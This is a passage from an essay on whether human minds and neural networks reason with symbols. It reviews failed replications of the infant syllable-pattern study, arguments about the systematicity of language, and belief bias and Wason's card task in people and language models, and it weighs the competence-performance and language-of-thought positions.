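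An eliminativist could answer that the fits, however good, are only approximate. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a short symbolic program could do all their tasks perfectly, so they looked for symbols where symbols work best. Much of ordinary language is less regular, and neural networks handle it better than any known symbolic program, perhaps because of the part of the vectors that the fits leave unexplained. The edits make it hard to dismiss symbols as merely a convenient description in the tasks tested, but they do not show how much of a language model's ordinary work depends on symbols.

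McCoy and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether GPT-OSS's errors follow a pattern, as limitivists expect, or are noise. They suspect, though, that the departures from exact symbols help networks combine strict rules with statistical judgement.

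## How far people separate form from content

Limitivists expect a network's departures from exact symbols to follow a pattern, as people's departures from logic do. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that people are systematic. Psychologists have since looked for rules over variables in infants and for effects of content on adult reasoning, and both lines of research make that assumption look less secure.

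### Infants and syllable patterns

The best-known evidence that people use variables before they can talk comes from a 1999 study by Marcus and three colleagues. Sixteen seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to synthetic speech made of three-syllable "sentences". Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and the others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". Each infant then heard 12 test sentences made of new syllables, half in the familiar pattern and half in the other, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Each sentence came from the direction of a flashing light and repeated until the infant looked away or 15 seconds had passed. The team measured how long the infant looked, because infants often look longer when something seems new.

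| Patterns compared | Infants who looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern | Average for familiar pattern (seconds) | Average for unfamiliar pattern (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| ABA and ABB, with better-controlled sounds | 15 of 16 | 5.6 | 7.35 |
| AAB and ABB | 16 of 16 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

The later experiments addressed two simpler explanations of the first experiment's result. Some of the original sentences shared a sequence of consonant types, so infants might have learned that sequence instead of the pattern of syllables. They might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so a later experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain one.

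The test syllables were new, so an infant who had learned only which syllables tend to follow others could not have told the test sentences apart. Marcus and his colleagues simulated a simple recurrent network, which failed for the same reason. They concluded that infants learn rules such as "the third item is the same as the first", in which any syllable can fill either position.

Other researchers soon built neural networks that reproduced the result. A fairly crude device could also succeed by detecting whether two neighbouring syllables matched and whether the match came early or late in the sentence. AAB has an early match, ABB has a late one, and ABA has none. The device would respond to a relation between syllables rather than to the syllables themselves, but it would have no variables to use in other rules.

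A more basic problem is that the result has failed to replicate. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, played the original syllables to 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for an average of 6.60 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.52 seconds when it was familiar.

*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, run in 30 laboratories with new syllables that infants from many language backgrounds should be able to tell apart. The analysis included 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months. At the upper end of the estimate, infants looked about 3 per cent longer for the unfamiliar pattern, compared with 43 per cent in the first 1999 experiment. Thirty of the 31 samples showed no significant effect. The infants' age, their exposure to other languages and the method of measuring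 their attention made no detectable difference to the result.

These studies do not prove that infants cannot learn the patterns. Looking time is an indirect measure, and an infant who has learned a pattern may find both kinds of test sentence equally interesting. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that Dutch infants may have needed more than two minutes to get used to English syllables. That explanation is a problem for the view that infants learn algebraic rules because, as Visser and colleagues point out, a rule over variables should work for any syllables an infant can tell apart. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 91 studies that found a much smaller average effect than the original experiments did, but a larger one for speech and other meaningful material. If infants learn ABA from some sounds and not from others, their learning depends on content.

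### Whether language is systematic

Fodor and Pylyshyn took language as their clearest example of a systematic capacity. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, argues that it is not systematic in the usual sense. Nobody expects "jumps sings" to be a sentence because "Mary sings" is one, so the claim can apply only to words of the same kind. It then says that if two words are of the same kind, any context that accepts one accepts the other. English breaks this rule constantly:

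| Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|
| John put his gear down | John put his gear |
| John stowed his gear | John stowed his gear down |
| Alice showed Martha the book | Alice described Martha the book |
| The basket is full | John is fond |
| The men each read the book | The men every read the book |

Johnson rejects the reply that "put" and "stow" must belong to different kinds. It would make any language systematic, because one can always divide a kind until the exceptions disappear. It would also describe English poorly. "Boil" allows "the meat boiled" but not "Mary boiled" in the sense that she boiled something. "Eat" allows "Mary ate" but not "the meat ate". "Cook" allows both patterns. Linguists explain this with two overlapping kinds of verb that both include "cook". Putting the three verbs into three separate kinds would hide what "cook" has in common with each of the others.

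A better classical reply is that these gaps are in grammar, not in thought. Johnson asks only whether a sentence is grammatical, and notes that "the child seems sleeping" has a clear meaning although it is ungrammatical. Similarly, anyone who hears "Alice described Martha the book" knows what the speaker means. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires only that someone who can think of Alice showing Martha the book can also think of Alice describing it to her. If people can do this, thought may be more systematic than the language that expresses it.

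Johnson argues that the systematicity of thought has similar problems. A classicist needs a way to decide which ideas are of the same kind without checking which combinations people can think. The original example still holds, since John and the girl are presumably ideas of the same kind on any reasonable account, but it is much less clear how many other examples do.

### Belief bias and Wason's cards

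People can often think two thoughts of the same form without reasoning about them in the same way. For example, many people accept that if all students read and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays. If "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", far fewer accept the conclusion that some students are professors. Both arguments have the same form and are invalid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, may not include any students.

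People tend to judge an argument's validity partly by whether they find its conclusion believable, which psychologists call belief bias. In a classic study, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues recount in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). People also sometimes rejected valid arguments because the conclusion was unbelievable, but this tendency was weaker.

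The psychologist Peter Wason devised another test. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over D and 7, because only a D paired with some other number would break it. Most people choose D, but they are much more likely to add 3 than 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. Even among mathematics students and academic mathematicians, fewer than half correctly solved a version with an arbitrary rule.

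When the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly choose beer and 16. A machine that applied one operation to every rule of the form "if P then Q" would do no better on the rule about drinking than on the rule about letters.

A classicist can object that the two rules may not have the same form in people's minds. The drinking rule is about what people ought to do, and people check it by looking for offenders. The card rule describes some cards, and people check it by finding out whether the description is true. This may explain some of the difference between the two versions of Wason's task, but it does not explain belief bias, where both arguments consist of plain statements.

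### The same effects in language models

Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of these tasks to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. They also added an easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" The right answer is that seas are smaller than puddles, which is false in the real world.

On the easy task, people and models were usually right, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all the models showed belief bias. On Wason's task, people had to choose exactly two cards, and overall they did not do significantly better than guessing, which would succeed one time in six. The models generally did better than people. Like people, they did better with realistic rules, although this advantage was only marginally significant in two of the models.

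Models also tended to get the same individual syllogisms wrong as people did, and were less confident about those that people answered slowly. The models are old, but the comparison still matters for the argument about minds. Critics had cited sensitivity to content as a reason to doubt that language models really reason, and by that standard people don't really reason either.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and language models. Yang and colleagues found traces of individual tokens in a language model's codes for variables, which would fit this view. But similar errors do not imply similar mechanisms. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. They may also have learned to expect believable conclusions because most of what people write is believable. Lampinen and colleagues note that people could have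 acquired their biases in either way too.

### Competence and performance

Classicists usually attribute errors like these, and people's mistakes in Lake and Baroni's miniature language, to performance rather than competence. Someone who forgets to carry a digit in a long multiplication still knows how to multiply. Likewise, people's rules of inference may be perfectly formal even if limits on memory, attention or effort often prevent people from applying them.

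The danger is that the defence can explain away any error at all. To make it testable, its supporters have to name a limit and predict what will happen when somebody removes it. Lampinen and colleagues' results provide some rough tests:

- **Effort:** The researchers offered one group a bonus for doing well on Wason's task. Neither its accuracy nor its content effects differed significantly from those of the group without a bonus, so lack of effort is probably not the main problem.
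- **Time:** People who took longer were more accurate. But the slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance only on the realistic rules. There were hints of an improvement on the arbitrary rules, but not enough data to confirm it. These people also chose to take longer, so they may have differed from the others in ability or interest.
- **Difficulty:** Content had no detectable effect on the easy task and large effects on the harder ones. That is what the defence predicts, but one would also expect it if reasoning were sensitive to content all along and easy problems left little room for error.

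A more precise version of the defence is easier to test. Suppose that people work out whether a syllogism is valid with probability p, and otherwise judge it by its conclusion. When they judge by the conclusion, they accept the argument with probability b if the conclusion is believable and u if it is not. For believable conclusions,

chance of accepting a valid argument = p + (1 − p)b

chance of accepting an invalid argument = (1 − p)b

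The difference is p. For unbelievable conclusions, u replaces b and the difference is still p. If p is 0.4, b is 0.9 and u is 0.2, the theory predicts:

| Conclusion | Accept if valid (%) | Accept if invalid (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 94 | 54 | 40 |
| Unbelievable | 52 | 12 | 40 |

Belief would then affect how often people accept arguments, but not how well they distinguish valid from invalid ones. Lampinen and colleagues found instead that people were more sensitive to validity when the conclusion was unbelievable, although not every study finds this. The classic study's figure of 90 per cent is also a problem for this theory. If people accept 90 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, then (1 − p)b is 0.9, so p is at most 0.1. This means they would use their logical competence on at most one in ten of those arguments.

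A classicist could answer that people check an argument more carefully when they dislike its conclusion. The rules of inference would still be formal, but content would determine when people use them. If so, the difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions should disappear when an experimenter gets people to check both equally carefully. Any remaining difference would be hard to attribute to a lack of care.

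Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory for people's trouble with deeply nested clauses, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some of neural networks' failures on long sequences may have a similar explanation. A classicist who excuses people's errors but not those of networks therefore needs independent evidence about the limits of each.

### Whether the behaviour still points to symbols

Griffiths and colleagues use the successes of neural networks to question the classical argument. Psychologists inferred that the mind uses symbols because people combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from few examples, and for a long time only symbolic models could do these things well. Neural networks now do them too, so the behaviour no longer shows that the mind uses symbols. Even for GPT-2, released in 2019, about 67 per cent of the sentences it generated had a syntactic structure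 that no sentence in its training text shared.

Evidence favours one theory over another only to the extent that it is more probable if that theory is true. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a symbolic mind has a 90 per cent chance of behaving systematically. If a mind without symbols had a 1 per cent chance, observing systematic behaviour would multiply the odds in favour of symbols by 90. If it had a 60 per cent chance, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.5. Networks that behave systematically can therefore weaken the argument for symbols, by making the higher figure more plausible, without proving that the mind has no symbols.

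Griffiths and colleagues want psychologists to keep symbolic theories. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes the system uses, and the implementation level concerns their physical form. One can explain bird flight by the principles of aerodynamics or by the workings of feathers and muscles. Similarly, a grammar may correctly describe what speakers have to learn, even if their brains only approximate it with a process more like a neural network's.

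This is a good reason not to infer symbols from adult behaviour alone, but a classicist can still reply in two ways. The first is that language models may behave systematically because they have learned to implement symbols, in which case the behaviour would still be a sign of symbols. Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility, and the experiments on attention heads and role-filler codes give it some support.

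The other possible objection concerns the amount and kind of training. Language models learn from trillions of words, including a lot of computer code, whereas people learn language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained on a child's scale do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. The comparison of odds depends on the probability that a mind without symbols would become systematic from a child's experience, which may still be fairly low.

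*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), a blog post by one of the researchers behind the content-effects study, goes further than Griffiths and colleagues. It argues that manipulating symbols is a skill people learn with effort, usually with the help of external symbols such as written equations, rather than an innate part of human thought. In one of the writer's experiments, people worked through examples from an area of algebra and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules.

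The post finds the same pattern in AI. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system that reasoned in a formal language reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached the gold-medal standard. A general-purpose language model has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for almost 90 years. The post concludes that symbol systems are useful tools for an intelligent system but are not what makes it intelligent.

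That conclusion may be right about mathematical insight, but difficulty with explicit logic is weak evidence against the symbols Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. A mind could follow rules without being able to state them, so people may find formal logic difficult even if they think in symbols.

### The case for a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, defend the view that much of the mind uses a language of thought, a system of mental representations with a structure like that of a language. They identify six properties of such a system:

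- **Discrete constituents:** representations have separable parts.
- **Role-filler independence:** a role stays the same whatever fills it, and a filler stays the same in any role.
- **Predicate-argument structure:** representations apply properties and relations to individuals, as "loves" applies to John and Mary.
- **Logical operators:** there are elements that work like "not", "and" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity:** a representation can serve as a premise in many different kinds of inference.
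- **Abstract content:** representations can stand for things in general terms, without the specific detail of an image.

A system could have some of these properties without the others. If they regularly occur together, a common language-like format would explain why. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for these properties together in vision, unconscious reasoning, the abilities of infants and animals, and mathematical models of learning. Their case is much broader than the 1988 argument, which depended mainly on the systematicity of thought and inference.

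Evidence from animals and infants also avoids part of Griffiths and colleagues' argument. Language models learned from text and code that people had already produced with symbol systems. Animals and young infants have had little or no such training, so if they represent the world in a language-like way, they did not learn to do so by imitating a symbol system. But this evidence depends on the reliability of the individual experiments. The failed replications of the syllable study show that even a textbook finding about infants can be unreliable, though they do not discredit experiments on other abilities.

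Effects of content do not refute the theory either, because a mind could have a language of thought alongside other kinds of representation. Belief bias might come from associations that compete with formal reasoning. But as with the appeal to performance, the theory needs to predict when these other processes will take over, or it could fit almost any result.

Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that predictions based on discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators each fit actual human thinking poorly. In Lupyan's view, the language-of-thought theory describes how people ought to think. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call the theory a "working hypothesis" in the title of their reply to commentators, a more modest claim than Fodor and Pylyshyn's.

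Role-filler independence is the property most relevant to systematicity, and it is hard to test directly in people. Researchers can use patching to test whether a role in a language model survives a change of filler, but doing this in a human brain is impractical. Griffiths and colleagues therefore want tasks that differ from anything in a model's training data, and comparisons of errors and response times as well as accuracy. A symbolic theory would gain support if it predicted people's mistakes and response times better than a network that had learned from similar experience.
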